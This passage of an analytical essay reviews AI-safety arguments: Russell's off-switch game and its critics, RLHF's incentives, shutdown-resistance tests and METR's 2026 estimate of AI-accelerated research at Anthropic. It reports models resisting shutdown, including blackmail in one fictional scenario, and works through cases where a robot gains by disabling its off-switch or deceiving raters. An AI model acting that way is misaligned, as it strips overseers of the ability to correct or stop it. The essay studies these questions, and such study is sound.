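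where θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how she trades one for the other. Her θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Robby the robot knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Harriet moves first and makes two paper clips, two staples or one of each. Robby watches, and then makes 90 paper clips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Fifty paperclips and fifty staples are worth 50 to Harriet whatever θ is. Ninety staples are worth 90(1 − θ), which is more than 50 only if θ is below about 0.444. Robby does not know θ, so he uses his average estimate of it.

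It seems natural for Harriet to make two staples, since she prefers them. But Robby would conclude that θ is probably low and make 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If she makes one of each, he concludes that θ is near the middle and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The lesson costs her almost nothing, because two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. Adding her own items to Robby's gives these totals:

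| Harriet makes | Robby makes | Total value to Harriet when θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | 46.92 |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51.00 |
| Two paper clips | 90 paper clips | 45.08 |

With a stronger taste for staples, she should make two staples after all. Two staples followed by Robby's 90 give her 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of each gives her 51. She is indifferent when

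92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

By symmetry, she should switch to two paper clips when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. Between 0.446 and 0.554, she should make one of each. Robby can work this out too. If he sees two staples, he knows θ lies between 0 and 0.446, with an average of 0.223, so his best response is to make 90 staples. Neither player can do better by changing strategy. If Harriet ignored Robby, she would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5.

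Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a robot learned to find its way around a grid from a simulated person's demonstrations. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better when the demonstrator tried to teach it than when she did what was best for her at the time. The perfect solution assumes that both players can agree on their strategies in advance, which the researchers concede is "clearly infeasible in reality". Harriet also has to know her own θ, that Robby is watching, and how he will interpret her, and people who use a household robot will often know none of these things.

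### The off-switch game

Russell's answer to Omohundro uses the same idea. Robby is considering an action but does not know its value to Harriet. He can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling his off-switch. He can propose the action and wait for her to either let him go ahead or switch him off. Or he can switch himself off, which has a value of 0.

Suppose he thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If Harriet never makes a mistake, she lets the good action through and stops the bad one:

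acting at once = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

deferring to Harriet = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Robby does better with a working off-switch, because Harriet's decision gives him information he lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot serving a perfectly rational human never gains by disabling the switch, and strictly gains by keeping it whenever the robot's action might turn out either good or bad.

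In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that most AI researchers overlooked uncertainty about the objective, for reasons unclear to him. In the 1980s they accepted that a machine would be uncertain about the state of the world, but went on treating its objective as certain. This does no harm if the machine can get no further evidence about the objective. Without it, Robby may as well treat an action worth 4 on average as worth exactly 4. His uncertainty matters only because Harriet can still give him such evidence.

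Harriet will sometimes be wrong, however. Let e be the probability that she makes the wrong choice, whether by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Then

deferring to Harriet = 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only when e is below 1/3. If she decides by tossing a coin, so that e is 1/2, deferring is worth 2 and Robby will bypass her. The limit also depends on how sure he is. If p is the probability that the action is good, the same calculation shows that he defers only when e is below 2(1 − p)/(2 − p):

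| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Robby defers if Harriet's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 2% |

A robot that is certain of its objective will not tolerate any human error. The off-switch paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler does not, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a very uncertain robot cannot identify useful actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also admit that their robot can learn about the objective only from whether the human uses the switch. If it had another source, it might disable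 the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself.

In *Possible Minds*, Russell presents only the encouraging part of this result. He writes that the robot's incentive to preserve the switch comes directly from its uncertainty about human preferences, and he discusses human irrationality only later, as an obstacle to learning those preferences. He does not say that human error can remove the incentive, or that a robot that learns well will gradually lose its reason to defer. Bypassing Harriet is better for her if the robot's confidence is justified, but people want an off-switch mainly for cases where that confidence is unjustified.

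### Machines that are confidently wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works out what happens in that case. A machine can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the machine calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ. A machine with this error always rates the risky option above the safe one, so nothing the human says about θ can change its choice. In the 5 per cent of cases where the error is present and θ is 1, the machine calculates a payoff of 54, but the actual payoff is −50. These cases take 2.5 off the average payoff, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does.

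Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine's calculations give it no reason to obey. If the programmers instead build the machine to obey the command regardless of its calculations, the human can secure an average of 0.9. Even this fails if the machine finds a way around the button. Carey concludes that because an off-switch is meant for cases where every other precaution has failed, it should depend on one small, carefully checked component rather than on the machine's entire model of human values. This seems to be the most serious objection to Russell's use of the off-switch game, since CIRL makes obedience depend on the component people worry will fail.

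A machine can pursue the wrong objective even when its code has no errors. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that infers what its owner wants. When the owner is not perfectly rational, the second robot can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it gains most from disobeying the least rational owners. This assumes that its model of the owner is right. If the model leaves out something the owner cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and may do worse than a blindly obedient one. If the model includes irrelevant factors, the robot obeys more. The paper therefore recommends giving robots the richer model and erring on the side of obedience. This leaves a version of Russell's original problem, because designers who could not list everything that matters in an objective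 now have to list everything that might matter in a model.

A machine may also have good reason to bypass a person who makes no mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, another paper with Russell as a co-author, describe a woman who wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has code that suits just one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

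| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. This averages 1 over the four cases. If the assistant runs the older code without asking, and asks only about the newer code, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So even though the two share a goal and both reason perfectly, the assistant serves her better by sometimes acting without asking. Full communication would solve the problem, but partial communication can make it worse. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information led the assistant to defer less.

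*Human Control*, a 2023 paper, proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if four conditions hold. Few real situations would meet all four, which include that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed.

### Griffiths and Dragan on imperfect people

Russell admits in his essay that people are "irrational, inconsistent, weak-willed, and computationally limited", so their actions don't always reflect what they want. For example, someone who loses a chess game was usually trying to win, and a robot that took his moves as evidence of what he wanted would badly misjudge his goal.

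Tom Griffiths's example of cancer raised the same problem, and his essay is about how to solve it. He imagines an automated assistant that plans a household's meals. It observes that its owner enjoys dessert most, so it plans meals made up entirely of desserts. It hears the owner complain about having no free time and sees that the dog takes up much of the owner's day. Because it has also learned that the owner likes protein, it starts to look for recipes that use dog meat. Each inference fits the behaviour the assistant has observed, but the assistant goes wrong because it has a poor theory of the person behind that behaviour.

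Griffiths describes two kinds of theory that psychologists could offer. One treats people as rational, which gives predictions for any situation, but many of them are false. The other, from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes the rules of thumb that people really use. It is more accurate, but it does not predict which rule someone will use in a new situation. Griffiths hopes to combine them through "bounded optimality", the idea that people strike a sensible balance between making mistakes and spending too long thinking. For example, Amazon lists four thousand manual toothbrushes, so it is sensible for a shopper to choose one without reading about them all. A machine that allowed for this would not infer from a quick choice that the shopper had carefully compared the other brushes and judged them worse.

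Better models of this kind would help Robby tell reliable instructions from unreliable ones. A self-driving car should give up control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who has pressed the wrong button. But the off-switch game suggests that better models could also weaken Robby's reasons to defer. If he learns that Harriet makes more mistakes than he had assumed, he will have reason to overrule her more often. Griffiths's research would make machines better at working out what people want, but would not necessarily make them stop when told to.

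Dragan, who co-wrote the CIRL and off-switch papers, starts with how robots represent people. Engineers have often treated a person as a moving obstacle, like a ball that will keep rolling in the same direction. That fails when a driver finishes changing lanes or someone turns into the bedroom. Predicting what people intend and planning around it does not help much, because people also respond to the robot. A car that only predicts and gives way will confuse other drivers, like motorists who get stuck at a four-way stop. Dragan wants robots to allow for their own influence on people and to move in ways that make their intentions and limitations clear.

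She also proposes that robots treat a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. The machine in Russell's ocean example would then treat the omission of oxygen as a probable oversight and ask about it. This is perhaps the most practical suggestion in any of the essays on this problem, because designers will keep writing objectives anyway and the machine would not take them literally.

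Russell and Dragan both leave open whose preferences should count. An autonomous car has passengers and a designer, and it shares the road with pedestrians. Dragan writes that AI research can provide ways of combining these people's values but cannot decide which way to use. Russell suggests that it may be best to give no weight to the preferences of people who enjoy the suffering of others. That is a reasonable rule, but somebody would have to build it in, because the robot would not learn it from human behaviour.

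### George Dyson's third law

George Dyson doubts that anyone can prove a machine safe. His essay lists three laws of artificial intelligence. The first, from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, is that an effective control system must be as complex as the system it controls. The second, from von Neumann, is that the simplest complete description of a complex system is the system itself. Dyson's "Third Law" is that a system simple enough to understand will not be complicated enough to behave intelligently. In the extract published by Long Now (2019), he argues that it is still entirely possible to build a working brain without knowing how it works, so he rejects the comfort some people take in assuming that nobody can build what nobody understands. He concludes that provably good AI "is a myth" and that people's relationship with true AI will always be one of faith.

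Dyson does not derive his law or say how to measure understanding, but deep learning fits it quite well, since nobody can easily read a network's rules from its weights. The law does not refute Russell's theorems, because they apply to any machine that solves the game correctly, whether or not anyone understands how it works inside. But the theorems cannot prove that a particular trained network is such a machine, and Dyson's doubt is justified on that point. In Carey's example, the machine has a sign error, so it does not satisfy the assumptions of the off-switch theorem, even though the theorem is true.

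Dyson also differs from Russell about where control comes from. Suppose a company gives drivers a live traffic map in exchange for reports of their speed and position. Before long the map is steering the traffic, although nobody is at the controls. Dyson calls this analog computing, because the system treats streams of bits statistically instead of following a program step by step. If control can arise this way, giving each machine the right purpose may not prevent it.

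Russell would look for the objective behind Dyson's traffic map. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that social media algorithms designed to maximize clicks learn to change their users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. The map has an objective too, presumably to get each driver home quickly. It may therefore be a case of Russell's problem, in which an objective that is harmless for one driver has large effects when millions follow it. Even so, Dyson has identified an effect of many people using the same system, which Russell's game of Harriet and Robby leaves out because it has only one person and one machine.

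### What developers built instead

Companies trained the chatbots and other assistants of the 2020s with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than Russell's method. After a language model has learned from a vast amount of text, people judge which of its answers are better, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell and Dragan co-wrote, calls RLHF the dominant way to train general assistants. It describes assistance games, the newer name for CIRL and its relatives, as "poorly studied" by comparison.

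RLHF, like Russell's proposal, takes its evidence about what people want from their behaviour. But it does not encourage the model to stay uncertain about a user's goals. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it discourages clarifying questions, since the model gains most from a single answer that people rate highly. People can also be fooled into approving of unhelpful answers, and training then rewards deception. This is a mild form of the failure Russell described in 2019, when he warned against a machine that maximizes the scores people give it.

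In an assistance game the machine's payoff depends on what the person really wants, not on her rating, so it gains nothing by fooling her. The method had been limited to toy problems because the machine must plan while considering a huge number of possible goals, and it needs an accurate model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues addressed both difficulties in a version of the building game Minecraft, where a person has a house in mind and the assistant must help without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. Their program, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and rewards, then searches ahead for useful moves.

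A simulated builder working alone used about 200 building actions and finished 71 per cent of the house. With AssistanceZero it used 158 and finished 80 per cent. An assistant trained by a standard method of reinforcement learning contributed almost nothing, because it found early on that most guesses were wrong and learned to do very little. In a study with real players, they also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When it built some walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

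This is the best evidence so far that Russell's approach can work outside a small example, but Minecraft makes the problem easier because the player's goal is a definite arrangement of blocks, and each correct block scores a point. We have no comparable way to score a good life or even a good essay. Laidlaw and colleagues plan to replace RLHF with assistance games in training language models, but they have not yet done so.

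One of Russell's expectations has held up better. In 2019 he predicted that the written record of human behaviour would let engineers model people's preferences long before superintelligence arrived, and language models have since learned a good deal from that record. Thorstad argues that they learn general features such as theft, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if its training data included no such case. This makes it look less likely that a machine would destroy the atmosphere because its instructions did not mention oxygen. But Russell's argument was about the machine's objective, and a machine that knows what people want may still not pursue it.

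### Tests of shutdown behaviour

By 2026 researchers had tested whether leading language models would let people switch them off, and Thorstad reviews the results. Some models kept working on a task after learning that this would lead to their shutdown, and in one fictional scenario a model used blackmail to try to prevent it. Clear instructions to allow the shutdown removed most of the resistance, but not in every model. When other researchers explained the procedure or the reasons more fully, the resistance they were studying disappeared.

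Thorstad considers this weak evidence of catastrophic risk, because the tests were few and the main one involved no serious harm. That is fair, but the results do support Omohundro's more modest claim. Nobody had told these systems to preserve themselves, but shutdown would have interrupted their task. A sceptic can answer that the models were following ambiguous instructions, and the effect of clearer wording favours that reading. Even so, the tests are close to what Russell described, in which someone gives a machine an objective and leaves out an exception that seemed too obvious to mention. The researchers could add the exception afterwards, whereas Russell worries about exceptions that nobody thinks of in time.

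### Russell since 2019

Later in 2019 Russell published *Human Compatible*, in which he reduces his proposal to three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he lists problems that the principles leave open. People's preferences change, so it might be easier for a machine to change what people want than to provide it. He also does not know how to enforce a standard for safe AI, given that governments have not managed to contain ordinary malicious software.

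Russell's forecasts about technology have been less accurate than his diagnosis. In 2022 he called the language of existing systems "brittle and often parrot-like" and thought it too optimistic to expect general-purpose AI from more data and computing power alone. He expected the field to move back from pure deep learning towards systems based on logic and probability over the following decade. The decade is not over, but in 2025 the dominant method was still to train a very large network on text and adjust it with human feedback. AssistanceZero, which combines a neural network with explicit planning under uncertainty, is closer to what he had in mind.

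Other researchers continue to build on Russell's three principles. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from all of them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports a proof that, when a person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about that person's preferences. This makes uncertainty necessary, whereas Russell's essay could give the impression that it is sufficient.

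Russell's papers with colleagues suggest that he still thinks machines should remain uncertain about what people want, but now accepts that this uncertainty will not always make them defer to people. The 2024 paper on unequal information describes a trade-off between getting the best result for people and ensuring that a machine lets them switch it off. In 2019 he had presented the off-switch game as a case in which a machine would do both.

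## Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn: machines that could end human life

Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn share Russell's fear of a capable machine with the wrong objective. Their essays are about how far such a machine might surpass people and what would then happen to them. In 2014 the two men and several others founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangerous technologies and funds research into them. Brockman writes that while Tegmark was planning the institute, he cried in a London Underground station after visiting the Science Museum, wondering whether all of human progress had been in vain.

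### Tegmark on the physics of intelligence

Tegmark's essay, "Let's Aspire to More Than Making Ourselves Obsolete", uses two definitions of intelligence. As a physicist, he calls it a kind of information processing "performed by elementary particles moving around". He does not think intelligence is limited to the human level. If thinking is what happens when particles are arranged in a certain way, there is no reason to suppose the human arrangement is the best, and no law of physics forbids a better one. He does not argue that anybody knows how to build a machine more intelligent than humans.

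Tegmark takes his timing from a survey of experts by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The experts gave better than even odds that machines would reach overall human ability by 2040–50, and 90 per cent by 2075. They put the chance of superintelligence at 10 per cent within two years of machines reaching that level and 75 per cent within thirty. Tegmark then drops the subject because he thinks that on a cosmic scale it hardly matters whether AGI takes thirty years or three hundred. The timing does affect his own advice a good deal, though, since he wants researchers to learn how to make a machine adopt human goals before AGI arrives.

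Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. A superintelligent machine is then by definition better at accomplishing its goals than people are at accomplishing theirs, so it will prevail. It need not be malicious, just as people who flood an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam have nothing against ants.

The ant example illustrates the point about malice well, but the argument from definition skips a step. What anyone can accomplish depends on position as well as intelligence, so a brilliant prisoner can lose to a dull guard who has the keys. If the ability to accomplish goals includes having keys, money and factories, a superintelligence does win by definition. But then a program that only outthinks everyone is not yet a superintelligence, and Tegmark still has to explain how it would get those things.

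Part of the explanation, in Tegmark's account of economic incentives, is that people will hand them over. Whoever replaces a worker with something better and cheaper makes a profit, and customers benefit too. Scientific curiosity and the wish to live longer also build support for AI. Tegmark adds that anyone who expects people always to find new well-paid jobs is in effect predicting that AI researchers will fail to build AGI. That goes a little too far, because he defines AGI by cognitive tasks, which leaves out manual work such as plumbing, and some customers will pay for a human being even when a machine does the job better.

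Tegmark gives several reasons why so few people discuss where this leads. Some earn their living from the technology. People also evolved to fear concrete threats. In 1930, for example, nobody could have warned the public of a nuclear arms race by showing a film of a nuclear explosion. And people avoid thinking about dangers they believe they cannot affect.

Tegmark wants people to start by picturing a future worth having, because he thinks this would motivate them to work towards it. He then picks three of the twenty-three Asilomar principles, which came out of the institute's 2017 conference: avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, share the prosperity AI creates, and fund safety research. He argues that safety research is no more scaremongering than NASA's study of everything that could go wrong with a moon rocket, although NASA could delay its own launch. Tegmark admits that the first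 two aims require escaping bad Nash equilibria, in which nobody gains by changing course alone, but he does not say how to do this.

Tegmark writes that a superintelligence that obeyed its owner in everything would be like the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann "on steroids". He therefore takes both of Wiener's warnings seriously, and wants people to settle what goals a machine should have before anyone builds one that can reliably carry them out.

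### Wilczek's hardware and Church's electricity bill

Frank Wilczek, who won the Nobel Prize in physics in 2004, defends Tegmark's first premise more carefully. Neuroscientists have explained a great deal about minds by studying brains, and have never needed a mental force separate from the physical ones. Physicists have independent evidence, because they shield their most delicate experiments from stray magnetic fields, tiny earthquakes and passing cars, but have never had to shield one from the thoughts of people nearby. So mind comes from matter, and engineers could in principle reproduce what that matter does. Wilczek concludes that natural intelligence is a special case of artificial intelligence.

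Wilczek then compares machines and brains as hardware. He says that the advantages of machines "appear permanent" and those of brains "transient", a line that Brockman put on Edge's contents page.

| Advantages of machines | Advantages of brains |
|---|---|
| Speed: about 10 billion steps a second, against about 40 | Use of all three dimensions, where chips are nearly flat |
| Size: parts could be 10,000 times smaller than a neuron | Self-repair |
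| Digital memory that does not erode | Several hundred connections for each neuron |
| No fatigue, sleep or ageing | Growth that experience shapes |
| New parts are easy to attach | Senses and limbs that work together smoothly |
| Quantum computing may suit them | |

Wilczek's figure for speed is ten billion divided by 40, or 250 million, which he rounds up to "close to a billion". Lloyd writes in the same book that clock speeds stopped rising about fifteen years earlier, at a few gigahertz, because the chips were starting to melt. At 3 gigahertz the ratio is 75 million. That is still enormous, but it isn't a ratio of thinking speeds, because it compares one tick of a processor with one frame of human vision, during which billions of neurons are working at once.

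Wilczek guesses that engineers will need many decades to match the brain's advantages, but few centuries. His list of those advantages leaves out energy, which the Harvard geneticist George Church brings up in his own essay. When IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it drew 85,000 watts, and each opponent's brain used about 20:

85,000 ÷ 20 = 4,250

The brains were also doing much that Watson was not, such as controlling a smile. Church then compares the energy it takes to produce a mind. He multiplies the 100 watts a human body needs by twenty years of growing up, gets about 6 trillion joules, and says that manufacturing a computer on Watson's scale costs about the same. In the 2018 draft, at least, the multiplication is wrong:

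100 watts × 630 million seconds ≈ 63 billion joules

His figure fits the 10,000 watts he gives elsewhere for an average American's total energy use. If a body needs only 100 watts, the brain is a hundred times more energy-efficient than he thought.

Church's comparison is consistent with Wilczek's claim, which is about what physics allows. Watson was one machine, and the brain proves that 20 watts can be enough for human intelligence. Church thinks computers modelled more closely on brains might become a thousand times more efficient, which would leave them using only about four times as much power as a brain. But until engineers close that gap, anyone who wants many superhuman machines will have to build power stations for them.

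### Tallinn's two messages

In March 2009 Tallinn spent four hours in California with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety whose blog he had been following. Tallinn's essay, "Dissident Messages", compares what he learned from Yudkowsky with a message he had heard as a child in Soviet Estonia, that the Soviet occupation was illegitimate and had to end.

Tallinn describes how the first message spread. Dissidents stated it bluntly for half a century and suffered greatly for it. Artists and writers took it up next, followed by Party members. Those with more to lose watered it down, for instance by suggesting that Moscow might delegate some local matters in the long term. The blunt version eventually prevailed because it was true. Estonia became independent in 1991, and the last Soviet troops left three years later.

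The second message is that continued progress in AI may set off a runaway process that "will likely kill everyone" unless people put a lot of extra effort into preventing it. Tallinn tried to persuade his colleagues at Skype of this and failed. He later found that others had given the warning long before Yudkowsky, starting with the founders of the field. In 1951 Alan Turing told an audience that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* in 2000 of robots and engineered organisms that copy themselves. Tallinn also counted half a dozen hints of the problem in *The Human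 Use of Human Beings*.

When he wrote the essay, Tallinn thought the discussion of AI risk resembled Estonia in 1988, when people could raise the Soviet occupation without ending their careers but still hedged. He hears the same hedging from people who describe AI risk in terms of small probabilities and high stakes. He also cites a survey of researchers who had published at two major AI conferences in 2015, in which 40 per cent called risks from highly advanced AI at least "an important problem". He argues that if 40 per cent of experts thought there was a bomb on an aircraft, no one would wait for the other 60 per cent to agree.

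The survey does not support the comparison. Tallinn dismisses it as hedging, but someone can coherently think a danger important because it would be terrible, while giving it a chance of one in a hundred. The Soviet parallel shows how a true message can spread against powerful interests, but false messages can have lonely and courageous believers too. Estonians also knew that they were occupied, whereas Tallinn's second message is a forecast. His remark that those who deny AI risk often have money at stake, like Tegmark's remark about salaries, may explain why people would ignore a real danger, but neither remark is evidence that the danger is real.

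### From better machines to a dead planet

Tallinn's direct argument starts with evolution. For a hundred thousand years, human brains have been the most sophisticated mechanism shaping the future of the Earth, and a planet that used to produce forests now produces cities. Evolution made those brains without foresight, and quite quickly once there were animals, although the width of the birth canal limited their size. Humans became more powerful planners than evolution itself, and their future no longer depends on it. In the same way, they could build something that plans better than they do.

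He then asks what the new planner would do to its surroundings. People, unlike machines, need air at about room temperature and a pressure of about 100 kilopascals, with enough oxygen, and die within minutes without it. Tallinn expects a superintelligence to care about efficient computation, and warns that global warming might give way to global cooling. He does not spell out the physics, but the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings, so it is a tenth as much at 30 kelvin as at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. Refrigerating only the chips would not help, because the refrigerator would use up the energy saved. To get the full benefit, a machine would have to cool the whole planet or leave it for somewhere colder.

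Even a machine that planned to leave for deep space, where Tallinn says almost all the atoms and free energy are, would start on Earth and need factories and power here first. The argument is weaker on the machine's objective. Tallinn assumes a machine that values computation and gives no weight to people, which is the outcome Russell's research tries to prevent. The essay therefore makes a good case that such a machine would be deadly, but a much weaker case that people are likely to build it. The second case depends on the claim that a safe machine is harder to make than an unsafe one, which Tallinn defended later in the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021). There he called humanity the "minimum viable" builders of superintelligence, only just clever enough to manage it and so with little margin for error.

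Tallinn calls himself cautiously optimistic, and complains that people who discuss AI's effect on jobs miss the upside as well as the danger. He sees no need for anyone to lose, because the galaxy contains more star systems than the Earth has people.

### When improvement runs away

The runaway process is the one Chalmers described in Brooklyn, and whether it takes off is a question of two rates. Suppose each generation of AI makes research s times faster, and each new improvement takes h times more work than the one before. Then

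time for the next generation = time for the last one × (h ÷ s)

If the first generation takes twelve months and s is 2, the outcome depends on h:

| Growth in difficulty (h) | Months for the first four generations | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | All later generations fit within 24 months |
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | All later generations fit within 48 months |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Progress slows down |

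No real process can fit an endless series of generations into two years, and Lloyd's first objection in *Possible Minds* is that exponential growth always stops. An atomic explosion grows exponentially only until it runs out of fuel. Moore's Law, the doubling of computer power roughly every two years, was already running into quantum effects in very small transistors. Lloyd is right that growth stops, but his example supports the other side, because an atomic bomb can release enough energy to destroy a city before its fuel runs out. The danger depends on whether growth stops below the human level or far above it. Lloyd concedes that computers will probably match brains in raw processing power before the doubling ends, and Wilczek's list suggests that they could go further.

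Lloyd's next point, that raw computing power is not skill, is stronger. He thinks Microsoft Word peaked in 1995 and has been getting worse as features were added, even though computers became vastly faster. When he asked the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio whether computers would soon emulate the working of the brain, Poggio answered, "Not a chance." This is a good reply to anyone who predicts when superintelligence will arrive by counting operations per second, but Tallinn had an answer to it. In a 2019 interview, Palladium's *'We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power'*, he said that people might "pull an evolution" by applying enough computing power to a simple algorithm and getting intelligence without understanding how. He was unsure whether deep learning would go that far. In 2021 he told the Future of Life Institute that people who trained such systems saw no diminishing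 returns yet.

Later evidence favours Tallinn's view. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on tests by the research group METR, the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every three and a half months among recent models, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The tests covered only coding, on which AI companies concentrate, so other skills may have grown more slowly. Even so, more computing made AI more skilled in a way that it never did for Word.

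Lloyd also argued that machines could not bootstrap themselves, because learning from examples is as slow for them as for teenagers. But a trained machine, unlike a teenager, can be copied. If a company spent eighteen years training one, it could run a second copy the same day and a million more as soon as it had the chips. Slow learning delays the first machine of each generation but does little to limit what all its copies can do.

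### Anthropic in 2026

In 2018 nobody could measure whether AI was speeding up AI research. The best evidence now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the company that makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR went about it. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They took no payment. They compared the growth of Anthropic's internal capability index since October 2025 with its growth over the previous year and a half:

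| Method | Pace since October 2025, earlier pace = 1 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. They saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Much of their evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

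A single jump in AI progress would be less worrying than a lasting increase in its pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, but says that the unreleased models rule out a jump with no acceleration. A more sceptical commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump combined with a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits well, which still implies some acceleration.

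Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

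Twice the pace may sound modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows that it takes a much larger change in how fast researchers work. The power of a model depends on the computing used to train it and on the efficiency of the algorithms, and AI researchers directly speed up only the second. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and computing for experiments. If algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, and labour and experiments matter equally, then

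overall pace = ½ + ½ × √(speed-up of researchers)

| Speed-up of researchers | Overall pace |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 |
| 9 times | 2 |
| 49 times | 4 |

Cotra raises the estimate for a doubled pace from between four and nine to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra suggests imagining each researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside.

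The same formula can support both sides. Going from double to quadruple pace takes another fivefold speed-up of people who are already working nine times faster, which looks like Lloyd's diminishing returns. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that engineers can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but then they wait for computers, power and clean data. But copies of an AI researcher are cheap compared with training it, so another fivefold speed-up is easier to imagine than it would be with people. Cotra writes that if the gains keep compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She does not treat this as a settled forecast, and one year of data cannot show whether s will stay ahead of h.

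Tallinn told Palladium in 2019 that it might be a mistake to separate people developing AI from AI developing itself. Following his friend Eric Drexler, he preferred to think of people and tools as one system that improves the tools, with the tools gradually doing more of the work. This describes Anthropic in 2026 better than the idea of a machine that suddenly starts to rewrite itself.

The evidence bears on the part of Tallinn's sentence about faster progress, but not on the part about deaths. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving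 rapidly* that the skills that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure. That would make a threshold less useful as a warning.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

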